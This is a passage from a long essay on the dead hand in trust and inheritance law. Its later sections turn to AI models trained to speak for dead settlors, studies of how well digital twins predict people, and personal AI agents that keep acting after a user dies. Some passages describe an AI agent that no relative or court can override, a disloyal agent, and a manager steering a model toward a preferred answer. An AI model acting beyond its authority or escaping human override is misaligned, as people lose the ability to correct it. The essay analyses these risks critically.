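Lam doesn't find the examples persuasive. A lie about a dead woman may seem wrong because it hurts her friends or because the liar is malicious. If the lie hurts none of her friends and is told without malice, Lam thinks there is nothing wrong left to explain. He accepts that it is bad for someone's life's work to come to nothing. But most people leave little mark on the future, and nobody thinks the living violate their rights by failing to change that.

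He also argues that posthumous harm, if it exists, can be a reason not to follow a dead person's instructions. He imagines an author who devoted his life to a homeopathic cure for pneumonia and asked for his book about it to be published. His survivors know the cure doesn't work but publish the book out of respect, and hundreds of readers die. If making the author's work pointless harms him, then causing it to kill people surely harms him at least as much.

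This is convincing about dangerous projects, but most disputed instructions aren't dangerous. A professorship in parapsychology, one of Lam's other examples, wastes money but endangers no one, and its founder might still have wanted it after hearing every objection. Feinberg's view gives the living some reason to respect that wish, but it doesn't establish how much the wish should count against other people's needs, or for how long.

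### Does the earth belong to the living?

Jefferson's 1789 letter to James Madison is the best-known argument on the other side. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it and take what it produces. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of all adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no law, constitution or public debt should last longer. He applied the same principle to land given to churches, hospitals and colleges in perpetuity. He still held this view in 1824, when he wrote to John Cartwright that the dead "are not even things" and so can't have rights.

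He did not want to abolish wills. He wrote that a society may let the person named in a will take the property, but that person takes it under the society's law, not by natural right. The letter is therefore a better argument against perpetual trusts than against ordinary inheritance.

Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as land. In a passage that *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes, he wrote that these improvements "form a charge against the living", who can satisfy it only by carrying out the wishes attached to them. This seems fair to someone who drained a marsh or saved a fortune. But Madison's principle sets no point at which the living have done enough, and it is strange for a debt to remain owed in full after each generation has met it.

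Lechterman thinks Jefferson's comparison between generations and independent nations goes too far. A colonial government controls a country's main institutions, whereas a charitable trust usually pays for only part of some activity. A legislature can override a trust, for example by nationalising health care, and the living can spend their own money on something else.

Lewis Simes, the Michigan professor who opposed wait-and-see, was also concerned about fairness, because if one generation ties up its property forever, later ones can't decide what happens to it. Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, feared in 1759 that entails would eventually leave no land for anyone to buy. Hirsch and Wang think this argument is much weaker now because each generation creates new wealth. New wealth addresses the worry about running out of property, but it doesn't help people who live on an old fund and can't change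 its terms.

### Why may the dead keep wealth but not votes?

Lam opens with an imaginary country where people can leave a "perpetual vote" in their wills, for a party or a cause, and the government counts it in every election forever. Almost nobody would accept this. His argument against the dead's control of wealth runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's rights to vote and to make business decisions end at death, for good reasons. The dead can't learn new facts, and they don't have to live with the results.
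2. Rights over private wealth do not differ from these rights in any way that matters.
3. Rights over private wealth should therefore end at death as well.
4. The law should carry out a dead person's wishes only if doing so is good for the living.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Lam defends it by pointing out that people can trade all these rights conditionally and delay using them. For example, two voters in different states can agree to swap votes, and a manufacturer can promise to stay in a town for ten years in return for lower taxes. People may also care more about a company they founded than about their house.

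But votes and money already differ while their owner is alive. Pardee can give Walt $10,000, but she can't give him her vote, and no court would enforce her promise to vote as he wished. Democracies give each citizen one vote so that everyone has an equal say, without requiring equal savings. Since Pardee could never transfer her right to vote, it may reasonably end at her death even if her control over her savings doesn't.

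The business half of the comparison is no stronger, since founders can keep control of a company through a trust, as Hershey did.

These objections defend the ordinary will better than the perpetual trust. If Pardee leaves Walt $10,000 outright, Walt decides what to do with it, and she has no more influence than if she had given it to him while she was alive. If she sets terms for his great-grandchildren, she is still making decisions about a world she knows nothing about, which is what seems wrong with the perpetual vote. Lam's argument is strongest against long-lasting control, and his conclusion would have been more defensible if he had limited it to that.

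### Inequality and better uses for the money

Lam also worries about what would happen if everybody used the power. In his extreme case, every rich person refuses to let go of anything at death, and the living become caretakers of property they can't use. Real trusts have come nowhere near this, partly because fees, bad investments and large families shrink them. Adam Smith complained that entails kept land from people who would use it better, but this is less of a problem now that a trustee can usually sell. Trusts can still keep people from spending the income in the way that would help them most. Walt might be better off paying for a college course with money that he can get from the trust only for a house.

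Inherited inequality is a more serious concern. The law professor Ray Madoff argues that perpetual trusts are creating "an American aristocracy", as the ABA Journal reported in *States' Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says*. Instead of shrinking as it pays its beneficiaries, as an ordinary trust does, a dynasty trust can buy houses, paintings and aeroplanes for them to use. This keeps the property away from their creditors and from the tax on large estates.

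Time limits would reduce this advantage, but they wouldn't make inheritance equal. When a trust ends, the money usually goes to the same family. Some heirs then spend it, lose it in a divorce or give it away, which can break up the fortune. A society that mainly wants less inherited inequality would do better to tax large inheritances.

Freedom to choose one's heirs may spread wealth more widely. *Unfree Wills* (2026) examined 16,887 anonymous online wills from before and after a Swiss reform that reduced the shares parents must leave to their children. On average, the part of the estate that testators could leave as they liked rose from 39% to 58%. They left most of this increase to spouses and partners, but about a third went to charities and people outside the immediate family. This is evidence of what people want, at least among those who write wills online, but it concerns who receives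 the property, not how long the testator controls it afterwards.

There is less evidence about what the public thinks of long-lasting trusts. In *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities*, Dobris suggests that most people never notice the issue, because the rule is too technical to interest them and they are used to companies, charities and pension funds that last indefinitely. He describes his paper as an essay based on experience rather than a study, and people who have never thought about perpetual trusts can hardly be said to approve of them.

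### Judging a restriction when the donor makes it

Deleting conditions from existing wills may lead later parents to leave their children nothing. Suppose ten wills each leave $100,000 to a child on a condition about marriage, and a court deletes the conditions. All ten children are better off, and nobody else alive seems to lose, except perhaps whoever would have received the money if a child didn't meet the condition. But parents who write wills the following year may hear about the decision. If three of the next ten leave their money to a church because they can't attach a condition, their three children get nothing, when they could have chosen whether to meet the condition and inherit.

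Kelly (2013), in *Restricting Testamentary Freedom*, argues that courts and reformers too often judge a restriction ex post, by its effect on current beneficiaries at the time of enforcement, when the donor can no longer take the gift back. Kelly wants them to judge it ex ante, as of the time when the donor is still deciding whether to save, whom to benefit and on what terms. If donors expect courts to ignore their restrictions, they may save less or give differently, which can leave recipients as a group worse off.

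He thinks a court may have good reason to intervene if the donor lacked information, or if the terms harm outsiders or are unfair to later generations. In a review for Jotwell, Beyer explains how this applies to ending a trust early. The English rule, which lets beneficiaries collect the money when they all agree, may look better once the trust exists, but the American rule may be better for persuading a cautious parent to create one.

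Much of the disagreement about the dead hand comes from this difference in timing. Lam asks what would be best for the living at the time they decide whether to obey. Kelly would answer that the living include people who haven't written their wills yet. The lawyers in the Buck Trust case had a similar disagreement. Spending the money outside Marin County might have done more good, but it might also have made future donors trust community foundations less.

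Kelly's argument depends on donors knowing and caring what courts will do, and many probably don't. It also weakens as the restriction gets older. A donor with a 3% discount rate attributes only 5% of the value of control to the years after the first century, so a court that changes the terms in year 120 will do little to discourage the next donor. By then the interests of the people living under the trust should count for much more. Jefferson would have rejected this approach, because he denied that the dead had any right to bind the living, whatever good it did.

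### No limit, a fixed term or a power to revise

The living can reasonably limit how long the dead control property, because courts and trustees have to keep enforcing the owner's decisions, perhaps for three hundred years. Some libertarians hold that an owner who may consume property may also control it forever, but nobody has to do anything for an owner after she spends her savings on a cruise.

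A fixed term is one such limit. It is easy to understand and works even if nobody goes to court. Its main fault is that it ends good arrangements along with bad ones. For example, a trust might expire while it is paying for the care of a disabled great-grandchild, although a court could have the power to extend it.

The other possibility is to let a trust continue but give someone the power to change it. American law has been moving this way. In a 2025 Jotwell review of an essay by the legal historian Lawrence Friedman, Hirsch observes that as states let private trusts last longer, they also made them easier to modify. He thinks the two changes are connected, because people would not put up with outdated terms forever. On this view, the settlor's original terms may not govern a thousand-year trust for its full duration.

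Jefferson thought a power to repeal old laws would not work as well as an expiry date. Factions, bribery and unequal representation could stop a majority from repealing a law it disliked, so a law that expired was "much more manageable". Changing a trust involves similar obstacles. Someone has to notice the problem, pay a lawyer and persuade a judge, and a trustee who earns fees from the trust may prefer to leave it unchanged.

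In the reply that the University of Chicago Press reprints, Madison warned that a government needing regular renewal would encourage factions and might lapse altogether. This is a good objection to constitutions that expire, but a family trust can end without causing either problem. The trustee hands over the property, and if the beneficiaries liked Pardee's plan, they can put it into a new trust on the same terms.

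For private trusts, a term of about a century seems better than relying on revision alone. Donors lose little, and the decision eventually passes to people who know the circumstances. Courts would still need the power to change terms sooner, because a trust can go wrong within ten years. Hirsch and Wang add that the limit could vary with the kind of control. A trust that lets each generation decide how to divide the money does less harm than one that fixes every share and every permitted use, so there is a case for letting it last longer.

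### Charities and the problem of usefulness

A charity has no owners to take the property when a term ends, and its purpose may still be worth pursuing. Most American private foundations are set up to last forever. Lechterman reports that their number rose from 31,171 in 1985 to 92,990 in 2011, and that their assets, adjusted for inflation, grew from $95 billion to $641 billion.

The French economist Turgot attacked perpetual endowments in 1757. He argued that founders can't foresee what society will need, and that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, the living would have to dig up the tombs to find land to farm. Hobhouse later argued that endowments should always have a living owner who could manage them to meet present needs.

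Mill took a more cautious position in 1833. He doubted that even a prudent man could foresee what would be useful twenty or thirty years after his death, but he expected officials to raid endowments when short of money. He therefore proposed a review after a fixed period. Officials could change an endowment's purpose only if it had become obsolete, and they would have to choose a useful replacement as close as possible to the original.

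Thomas Betton's will shows why some review is necessary. Betton, an Englishman who died in 1723, left half the income of a trust "forever" to buy the freedom of British people enslaved in Turkey and the Barbary states of North Africa. That slave trade ended in the 1830s. If no one had the power to change the trust's purpose, that income would still be accumulating unspent.

Lechterman separates cases like Betton's, where the donor was wrong about the facts, from disagreements about values. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave Princeton University $35 million to train students for government service, a fund that had grown to almost $800 million by 2008. Princeton came to use the money for public service more broadly, and the Robertson family sued in 2002, insisting that the gift was for careers in the federal government. Princeton could argue that more of the useful jobs were now outside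 government, and the Robertsons could answer that they wanted to resist exactly that trend. Lechterman thinks a society benefits from hearing such unfashionable views, so he would let donors choose narrow, long-lasting purposes but have those purposes reviewed at intervals. Officials could keep the cost down by auditing a sample of trusts, as tax authorities do.

Goodwin, in *Ask Not What Your Charity Can Do for You*, doubts that anyone can write a legal test for whether a charitable purpose is still useful. She relies on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the right (basic justice and equal rights) and the good (people's differing ideas of what makes life worthwhile). A liberal government must enforce the right but stay neutral about the good. She thinks this explains why courts readily remove racial restrictions but hesitate to replace a purpose that has merely gone out of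 fashion. A judge who ruled that public service mattered more than federal service, for example, would be taking sides about the good.

Her account fits the Robertson and Buck cases well, because in both a judge was asked to decide which worthy cause deserved the money. It fits Betton's case less well, because a judge can find that no British slaves remain in Barbary without a theory of the good life. Some purposes fall between these cases because they still help a few people, but at enormous cost. For those, a judge probably has to make some judgment about what is worth paying for.

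Goodwin concludes that the answer must be a fair procedure rather than a standard of usefulness. Rob Atkinson, another law professor, would go further and leave the decision to the charity. Its trustees are alive, they know the work, and they would not have to spend years in court. The two sides in the Robertson lawsuit spent $80 million, more than twice the original gift, before settling in 2008.

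Atkinson's proposal would let charities decide a question in which they have an interest. Princeton would have decided for itself whether it still had to follow the Robertsons' instructions, and a university nearly always has other uses for $800 million. Goodwin notes that weak enforcement already tempts charities to ignore restrictions quietly. Making this legal would at least be more honest, but it would give careful donors a reason to keep their money or create their own foundations.

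Trustees can also use their freedom to avoid a donor's time limit. Brody describes an $11 million family foundation in Illinois that was supposed to end after fifty years. When the time came, its three trustees wanted to transfer all its assets to a new foundation whose board they dominated. The attorney general objected that the trustees could then stay in charge indefinitely, but in 2003 an appeals court allowed the transfer by two votes to one.

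## AI built to speak or decide for the dead

A protector who never met Pardee can only guess what she would have wanted. Some estate lawyers suggest consulting a computer model of the person who made the trust instead. *The Virtual Clone Trustee*, by lawyers at the firm Meltzer Lippe, imagines an immortal clone that shares a client's values and makes the same decisions, and presents it as the perfect trustee. Simple imitations of the dead already exist, but they are made for conversation, whereas the clone would help decide who gets money. CU Boulder (2025) reports that the partner of the musician Lou Reed, who died in 2013, created a chatbot from his writings, songs and interviews, and that start-ups such as HereAfter AI help people make posthumous versions of themselves from recordings.

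### Settlor-trained AI

A settlor-trained AI is a model built from a settlor's records to answer questions after the settlor's death as the settlor would have. Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, of the law firm McGuireWoods, worked out the idea in a magazine article in May 2025, and Murphy (2025) summarises it in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* The records might include emails, texts, social media posts, journals and the settlor's answers to hypothetical scenarios. Trustees would then ask the model questions that courts now have to answer, such as whether Beryl Buck would have shared her enlarged fortune with other counties, or whether Joseph Pulitzer would have sold a newspaper that was losing money.

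In Pardee's case, some of the best training material would be the letters she told Ruth to burn unread.

Software can't currently be a trustee. Most states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve. A program isn't a legal person, so Walt could not sue it and a regulator could not discipline it. Murphy and Hirsch suggest making the trustee a limited liability company with a human manager, whom the operating agreement could require to follow the model's directions. In the milder arrangements they describe, the model might only advise a human trustee, as a letter of wishes does but with the ability to answer questions, or it might share decisions with human co-trustees. In the most extreme arrangement, the model would be the main decision-maker, with minimal human oversight.

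The company settles who signs the cheques, but the manager's role is less clear. Murphy describes the manager as a safeguard against the model's errors. Suppose Ruth manages the company, Walt asks for $30,000 for nursing care, and the model refuses because it has misread an old email. Ruth can't correct the mistake if she has to follow the model, but if she can overrule it whenever she thinks it is wrong, the model is really an adviser. The company would still owe Walt a trustee's duties, whatever it had agreed with Ruth, and a company set up for this purpose might have little money of its own to pay him if he sued.

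Naming the model as a trust protector doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a protector who owes fiduciary duties has to be someone a beneficiary can hold to those duties. A settlor who keeps too much control through the model could also bring the trust back into the taxable estate or lose its protection from creditors. The private messages used to train the model might become part of the record in a lawsuit.

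### A document can be silent, but a model always answers

Pardee's will has no instructions for Carl if the glassworks fails. That omission is useful because it shows that she made no decision and that a living person now has to make one. Carl can ask a judge, who will hear from Walt and someone representing his future children, and then give reasons that a higher court can review.

An AI trained to speak for a settlor would normally answer a question about the glassworks as readily as one about a technology invented forty years after her death. Its answer might rest on a dozen emails in which she discussed the subject or on nothing she ever wrote, and could sound equally confident and equally like her in either case. Unless the system shows which records it used, Carl can't tell whether she made a decision or the model generated it.

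The law doesn't clearly provide for such an answer. A will needs a signature and witnesses, so Pardee's model can't amend hers by generating a new wish. A court considering equitable deviation might accept the output as evidence of her "probable intention", much as it might a friend's opinion, but the court could not cross-examine Pardee about it. The model would have real power only if the trust's terms granted it.

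Like a protector acting on private instructions, the model could also apply a condition that a court might refuse to enforce. If Pardee complained in hundreds of emails about people who marry outside the church, a model trained on those emails might keep giving reasons to refuse Walt's requests after his wedding. Each refusal might look reasonable on its own, so Walt would have to prove what caused the pattern.

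### How well models predict living people

Researchers can test these models on living people. They give a language model information about someone, ask it questions the person has also answered, and compare the answers. They often call such a model a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study, and has since been revised with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and removed questions that overlapped too closely with what the model had been given. Participants answered again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were. The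 table gives the share of answers that matched exactly on a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

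Personal information clearly helped, and the best of these predictions came within seven points of people's own consistency. But it did not help with the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share and whether to trust or cooperate with others. The average error was 0.27 for the model with demographic facts and 0.29 for the model with interviews and surveys. The choices in these games are closer to a trustee's work than opinions about politics or religion are.

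Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation. They scored each answer by how close it came to the person's own, so answering 6 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale earned 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, which is less impressive than it sounds because random answers scored 0.629. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734.

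Their other measure was whether differences between people also appeared between their twins. If Pardee is more generous than her neighbour, her twin should be more generous than the neighbour's twin. The correlation averaged about 0.20 for the twins and 0.145 for the demographic models, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship.

Twins do better on questions like those they were trained on. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used a German household survey with more than 900 answers per person. They tested twins of 500 people on 183 questions held back from training, and the best results were 78.8% on the closeness measure and a correlation of 0.59. More information improved the twins, as Murphy expects, but each addition helped less. Part of their advantage over the American twins probably comes from being tested on questions from the same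 survey as the training answers. A trustee is more likely to consult the model about something Pardee never discussed, so the new studies by Peng and colleagues are the more relevant test.

Emails and journals also differ from survey answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from text those people had written. In many set-ups the predictions stayed close to the population average, which can keep the average error low without capturing anything about the individual.

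A model of Pardee might therefore mainly predict what Ohio widows in general would want. That is a defensible way to run a trust, since intestacy law relies on a similar guess about what most people would want. But nobody presents intestacy law as the dead person's own decision, and a settlor who pays for an AI twin is paying for more than a guess based on the average person.

An AI that decides for the dead should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations had not compared a machine with a human impersonating the same person, and asks whether a machine can imitate someone more convincingly than that person's friends can. In medicine, relatives often have to say what an unconscious patient would choose, and they are often wrong. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues,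 2026) cites an early prototype that predicted treatment preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, on a par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. So a model could predict Pardee's wishes imperfectly and still do better than Carl, and it would more easily do better than a bank officer who never met her.

### Why accuracy today says little about fifty years from now

All these tests compare a model with a person who can still answer. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that a high questionnaire score shows a narrow kind of resemblance and doesn't track the person over time. Pardee's model would be most valuable decades after her death, when nobody can ask her whether it is right. Earp and colleagues describe the same problem with incapacitated patients and recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer. Such tests allow a fair comparison between methods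 but can't confirm any particular prediction about someone who can no longer answer.

It is also unclear which version of Pardee the model should imitate. It could imitate the woman who died in 2027, as if she had just been told about the world of 2077, or the woman she would have become if she had lived through those fifty years, seen Walt's marriage succeed and perhaps left the church herself. Equitable deviation is mostly concerned with the first version, since courts applying it consider what the settlor would have wanted if she had foreseen the change. A settlor who hopes to "stay in control" is asking for the second, because living people revise their opinions.

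Suppose the model is right about 90% of Pardee's yes-or-no opinions at death, and that she would have reversed 30% of them by 2077. If the model can't tell which ones, it matches her 2077 opinion when it was right about her opinion at death and she wouldn't have changed her mind (0.9 × 0.7), or when it was wrong and she would have (0.1 × 0.3), which adds up to 66%. Even a perfect model of Pardee at death would reach only 70%, so collecting more of her old emails can't fix the problem. The 30% is only an illustration, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

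A better model might predict how she would have changed. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 100 people from a British survey that had interviewed them fifteen times. Models given regular updates about each person's life reproduced the overall pattern of changing answers better than models given a fixed profile, and the improvement was significant for two of the three language models tested. Random life events helped little or not at all. The improvement came from information about the person's own later life, which doesn't exist for a dead settlor.

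Telling a model what has happened in the world may not be enough either. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated people who had answered repeated surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the models the date, background on the pandemic and news of current events. The models usually recognised this information, but it hardly changed their accuracy. One model's scores, for example, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770.

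Prediction has been harder over longer gaps. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) used people's privacy habits in 2014 to predict how a population would behave in 2023. The predictions scored 0.676 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.780 for profiles built from 2023 data. Attitudes lasted better than behaviour. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) predicted Americans' survey answers in 2019 from their answers between 1986 and 2011. The best model they tested was right 65% of the time, and they projected that larger models of the same kind would level off at about 77%. They tested fairly small models without the reasoning abilities of current leading systems, so that limit may not hold. But their task was much easier than Pardee's, with only eight years between the last known answers and the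 prediction.

People also change their minds because someone persuades them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents built from the records of 498 respondents to a South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. In other experiments, with invented citizens, between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides during a debate. Yet each group's final opinion was usually nearly the same when no agent could see what the others had said. Far fewer agents changed sides when they were given a one-line reminder of their starting position.

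This is awkward for anyone who hopes that Walt could reason with a model of his mother. How stubborn the model seems might depend on how the manager wrote the prompt. If the manager can ask repeatedly and in different ways, the manager could also use the model to get a preferred answer and attribute it to Pardee.

### A new kind of perpetuity

In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, Catanzaro (2024) argues that such systems threaten to create a "novel breed of perpetuities". States weakened the old limits on dead-hand control without expecting that machines could keep carrying out a dead person's intentions. He predicts a "Necrocracy", with property that nobody can freely sell, extreme concentrations of wealth and heirs who lose their autonomy. He wants legislatures to reconsider their decisions to weaken or abolish the rule against perpetuities and similar restrictions.

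The argument about autonomy is the stronger one. Precise written terms tend to become outdated, and a living person then has to step in, even when the settlor would have hated the result. A model could keep issuing new instructions to fit each new situation, so the settlor's apparent control would not fade as it does with written terms. The argument about property is weaker because a model can approve a sale as easily as forbid one. An adaptable model might even keep less property off the market than Pulitzer's written ban would have.

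Restoring the rule against perpetuities would also solve only part of the problem. It would eventually end most private trusts and the model's power over them. But Walt could still spend his whole life asking a model of his mother for money, because the permitted period could last that long.

Advocates of human oversight think the law can deal with the danger more directly. McGuireWoods quotes Murphy and Hirsch's conclusion that a model could be a decision-maker with "an appropriate level of balance" between the program and human-led oversight, though they leave open whether anyone should use a model this way. Brown, of Swansea University's law school, argues that a trustee's duties rule out an AI trustee, and that AI should do only operational work because discretion and judgment are central to trusteeship. Erskine (2026) worries in *The Fiduciary Vacuum* that AI is entering fiduciary decisions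 while the law that holds trustees to account is eroding.

Oversight can help Walt now if Ruth may refuse the model's advice and is responsible for her own decision. It becomes less reliable with time, because a manager appointed in 2090 will know Pardee only through the model and its records and will have little basis for disagreeing with it about what she wanted. A long trust that used such a model would need both human oversight and a time limit, because they address different weaknesses.

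### Trusts for AI companions

A settlor may also want to leave money for the benefit of an AI system. A private trust traditionally needs beneficiaries who can go to court, but the law now makes exceptions for trusts to look after a pet, preserve a frozen body or pursue another non-charitable purpose. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, thinks the law would most likely also permit a trust to maintain an AI companion forever.

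She argues that the old requirement served mainly to ensure that someone with a legal claim would watch the trustee. Suppose Pardee leaves $2 million to keep a companion program running after her death. The program can't sue if the trustee overcharges the fund, and Walt may have no right to complain about money that was never meant for him. A pet trust raises the same difficulty, but a pet eventually dies, while a program can run for as long as someone pays for it.

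Crawford objects that these trusts favour the settlor's wishes over people with enforceable rights, give trustees too much discretion and raise questions about who gets access to wealth. She would reclassify and rename them, impose stricter fiduciary duties and more oversight, and limit how long they last and how much property they can hold.

The cap on property matters because the companion may cost very little to run. If it needs $600 of computing a year and the fund earns 3% after inflation, $20,000 would pay for it indefinitely. The other $1,980,000 would accumulate without benefiting anyone, or give the trustee a reason to run the program more expensively. A time limit would also make a living person decide whether the companion was still worth keeping. If such a program could plausibly have interests of its own, ending the trust would raise a different moral question, but the case for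 having someone watch the trustee would be even stronger.

### A will that nobody can override

Hu and Long designed the Afterlife Delegation Protocol to explore what would happen if people didn't have to rely on trustees. The design is speculative, meant to provoke thought about a possible future rather than to become a product. A person would write a will through a long interview with an AI system, revise it over several weeks and test it in a simulation. After the person's death, an AI agent would receive the money and act on the will indefinitely. The agent would run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. It would pay for its own computing and could spend no more than its fund earned.

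The will would become unchangeable at death, and no relative, court or company could override the agent. The AI model could still be upgraded, so a later system might interpret the same words differently. The designers leave this problem unresolved. The agent would stop only in a way the will allowed, such as a vote by descendants or a court's confirmation. If the will allowed none, the living would have no way to stop the agent.

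The system would also have to establish that its owner was dead. Witnesses and official registries could provide evidence, others could challenge that evidence, and any authenticated sign of life would stop the process. Hu and Long admit that the system would eventually declare some missing people dead by mistake, and that a fund released at death is in effect a bounty on its owner's life.

The website so far only drafts and simulates wills, and no agent has been activated for anyone who has died. The designers report four early observations:

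- One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones, so as not to "look worse dead than I did alive".
- A participant from a Chinese ancestor-veneration background wanted it to bless the grandchildren each year, and imagined them sending it cryptocurrency as an offering.
- Some Buddhist wills told the agent to keep doing good deeds through the author's later lives, although an agent that never stops conflicts with the doctrine of letting go.
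- Christian participants wanted it to speak about them but never as them. One asked whether it could continue to atone for a wrong they regretted.

These individual stories come from people who chose to try an unusual website, so we can't infer from them how common each wish is. But they show that a legal category such as "the settlor's intent" can cover very different requests. Retouching photographs for centuries is odd but harmless. A standing order to make payments or judge relatives could hurt someone, and the features that stop an heir from ignoring the will would also stop a court from helping that person.

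### Consent to being imitated

Pardee may never have agreed to any of this. Her family could build a model of her from old messages after she died, and Walt might offer its answers to a court as evidence that she would have wanted him to have the money. He could bias the model by including her affectionate emails in the training data and leaving out the angry ones.

Arbel and Lopez (2025), in *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, surveyed Americans about using AI to emulate people after death. Respondents broadly supported educational uses and family-controlled memorials, but overwhelmingly rejected commercial and political uses, even by relatives. Arbel and Lopez propose that probate courts presume permission for family memorials and education, and forbid other uses unless the dead person explicitly consented. Evidence could rebut the presumption.

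This would protect the majority of people, who never think about the question. A model that decides who receives trust money is neither a memorial nor a teaching aid, so under the proposal it would presumably need Pardee's explicit consent. But her consent would settle only whether others may imitate her, and Walt never agreed to take instructions from the imitation.

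## What an AI agent should do when its principal is absent, incapacitated or dead

Pardee could leave software acting on her orders after she dies, even without a computer model of herself. Companies already sell personal AI agents that work through a user's accounts, and some users will die while their agents are still carrying out tasks.

OpenAI's AI agents, called dots, are always on, take on "ongoing responsibility" and work across the apps a user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A dot keeps working between conversations. The user decides what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time (OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*). For example, a dot might notice a price cut on a television the user has just bought and start a refund request once the user approves (OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

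### What happens to the account

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect in January, before the company launched Dots, and contain no rule about a user's death or incapacity. The nearest clause lets OpenAI close an account after more than a year of inactivity, but it applies only to people without a paid plan, and personal dots come with paid plans.

A paid subscription renews until someone cancels it. If Pardee died tomorrow, her dot might well keep working until her bank blocked her card and the next payment failed. OpenAI could then downgrade the account or suspend access, so the dot's last day would depend on her billing date. Muse has no subscription, so a missed payment would not stop it.

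Carl and Ruth would have trouble taking over. The terms forbid users to share their credentials, make the account available to anyone else or transfer their rights. Someone with the necessary authority may accept the terms for another person, which might cover Carl while he holds Pardee's power of attorney. But the terms don't explain how he could then use her existing account. None of the titles in OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help articles from November 2026, mentions a user's death, incapacity or executor, though an article might discuss them under another title. The streaming platform Kick publishes a procedure for deceased users and asks for proof of death and of the requester's relationship to the user or legal authority.

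In practice, whoever has Pardee's unlocked phone controls the dot. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval. New purchases should therefore stop if nobody touches the phone. But if Walt picks it up and taps the button, his approval looks the same as his mother's.

Ruth could ask OpenAI to delete the account. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* explains how people who can't sign in can make a verified request, and warns that subscriptions bought through Apple or Google must be cancelled separately. She should copy the dot's history first, because it may be the only record of what the dot did and why.

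### What scholars take from agency law

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the AI agent should consult the user, or whether it may pass work to other AI agents. Principals have long had these problems with human agents, who know more about the work than their principals do and may have interests of their own. Kolt argues that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and legal enforcement) may not work on software that operates at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to settle who is liable for them.

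In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare incomplete instructions with the legal concept of implied authority, which covers what an agent reasonably understands the task to require. If a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight, the agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has been unreliable, but an agent who spends $150 may owe the extra $50. Riedl and Desai also find that computer science has neglected two concerns of agency law, loyalty and disclosure. An AI agent would be disloyal if it bought an item for $450 instead of $425 because its provider had a deal with the seller. Disclosure matters because a seller needs to know whom the AI agent represents.

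In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software. They instead use it to identify harms, and look for ways to prevent them in the software itself. An AI agent usually reaches a bank or shop through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. The bank or shop can refuse a request made through the API, whatever the AI agent is trying to do.

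All this helps with a user who is alive. But the law on when authority ends can require an agent to stop even when the instructions are clear and the agent understands them perfectly. AI developers try to make their systems infer what a user wants, but a system that could infer Pardee's wishes perfectly before her death could still do so afterwards, so better inference would not make it stop. In *Hunt*, too, the power ended with Rousmanier's death, however clear his wishes had been.

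An AI agent isn't a person, so it can't be an agent under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, and the statutes that protect acts done in good faith were written for human agents. American law on electronic contracts lets a program's actions bind the person who uses it, but courts haven't settled how this works after that person dies. The answers below follow the rules for human agents because they are the most sensible starting point.

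### Five orders

Suppose Pardee dies on March 3 and the court appoints Ruth as executor on April 2. Pardee's dot holds these orders:

> 1. Pay the $150 rent on my storage unit on the first of each month.
> 2. Sell my 400 shares in the brewery if the price reaches $50.
> 3. Give $100 a month to the town library.
> 4. Send Walt a birthday message every June 9.
> 5. When I die, delete the folder called "Letters".

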